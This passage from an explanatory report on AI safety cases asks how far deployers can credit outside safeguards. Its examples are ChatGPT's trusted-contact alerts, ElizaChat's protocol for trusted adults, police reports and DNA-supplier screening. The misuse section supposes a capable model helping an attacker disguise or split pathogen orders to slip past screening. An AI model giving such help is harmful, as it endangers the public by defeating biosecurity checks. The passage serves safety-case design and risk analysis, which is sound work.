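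Both pilots also need a rule for changes. Michelle Mello of Stanford warned in a commentary on Doctronic that vendors may significantly change a tool after it is adopted without the same scrutiny. Agreement on one type of treatment, such as acne creams, or on one version of the software shouldn't count as evidence for the next.

### Alerting someone the user trusts

Conversational AI often hands over to people who have no medical training. In December 2024 Utah signed an agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a wellness app for teenagers. The agreement requires the company to have a protocol for passing severe cases to trusted adults, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. Because the agreement is with the company, it does not oblige those adults to answer.

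OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, may direct a user in distress to a crisis line or the emergency services. In May 2026 the company added an optional feature for adults, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. Automated monitoring looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
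3. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
4. Trained staff review the situation. OpenAI aims to complete this in under an hour.
5. If the staff see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app, with a request to check in.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts.

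OpenAI can set the number and training of its reviewers, measure how long they take and test them on past cases. It has no such control over the contact. Accepting the invitation doesn't oblige the contact to answer at any particular hour, and the contact can withdraw at any time. The message leaves out the conversation to protect the user's privacy, so the contact may not know whether the user has a plan or is in immediate danger.

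The one-hour target covers only the review. The contact must then see the message, understand it and reach the user. An hour's delay may matter little in a crisis that builds over days, but for a user who might act within minutes, the safety case would need to give the contact no credit and rely on what the chatbot does in the conversation.

How many users have a contact could matter more than how fast the contact responds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of users in serious danger have an active contact. The monitoring detects 70% of their crises, reviewers pass on 90% of those, half of the contacts see the message in time, and half of those manage to help:

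0.10 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 1.6%

The feature would help in about 16% of crises among users with a contact, which could save many lives in a service with very many users. But it would barely change the risk across all users in danger. A deployer could therefore have good reason to offer the feature and still be wrong to base a safety claim on it.

OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how many messages led anyone to help, and it does not use the messages to argue that ChatGPT is safe. It describes the feature as one of several layers of safeguards, which in the accelerator laboratories' terms is defence in depth without credit. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, adds that the feature does not replace mental health care and that users should not treat it as an emergency or crisis service.

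If a company did want to credit trusted contacts, it would have to follow the measured-help rule. Counts of messages delivered or crisis lines displayed would be weak evidence. The company could ask contacts afterwards whether they reached the user and how long it took, and ask users, with their consent, whether the contact helped. It should also look for harm, because an alert may make a frightened user stop confiding in anyone, or may go to a person who is part of the problem.

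A report to the police would raise the same questions. Officers can go to the person's home, but they need an address, and the company may know only an email account. A safety case would have to record what the officers found and did after each report, including whether their arrival made matters worse.

### Outside checks on misuse

Some users of a general-purpose model may want to cause harm, so its developer may need a safety case claiming, for instance, that the model won't enable someone to build a biological weapon. An attacker who gets dangerous instructions from the model may still have to buy DNA, and suppliers can check what is ordered against known pathogen sequences and refuse suspicious orders. The developer might want to count this screening as a further barrier.

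By the removal test, the developer has credited the suppliers if its claim would fail without their screening. Suppliers are an uncontrolled resource unless a contract binds them, which is unlikely when they do no business with the developer. Their help is also harder to quantify than that of the police, because attackers can choose their supplier. Suppose nine in ten suppliers screen their orders, and each of these catches 95% of the dangerous ones. Screening would stop about 86% of dangerous orders if attackers picked suppliers at random, but none if they knew which supplier didn't screen and ordered from it.

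The model's safeguards and the screening could also fail from a common cause. A model capable enough to explain how to make a pathogen might help the attacker disguise the order or split it among several suppliers. In that case, the developer can't multiply the chance that the model's safeguards fail by the average chance that screening fails. It would have to test whether screening still works against orders prepared with the model's help.

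The developer could instead write the screening down as an assumption and commit to restricting the model's answers on the subject if suppliers stop screening or attackers find a reliable way round it. The restriction would last until the safety claim holds again. This works only while the developer controls access to the model. Once the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with a copy can keep running it, so the safety claim has to hold without the suppliers' screening from the start.
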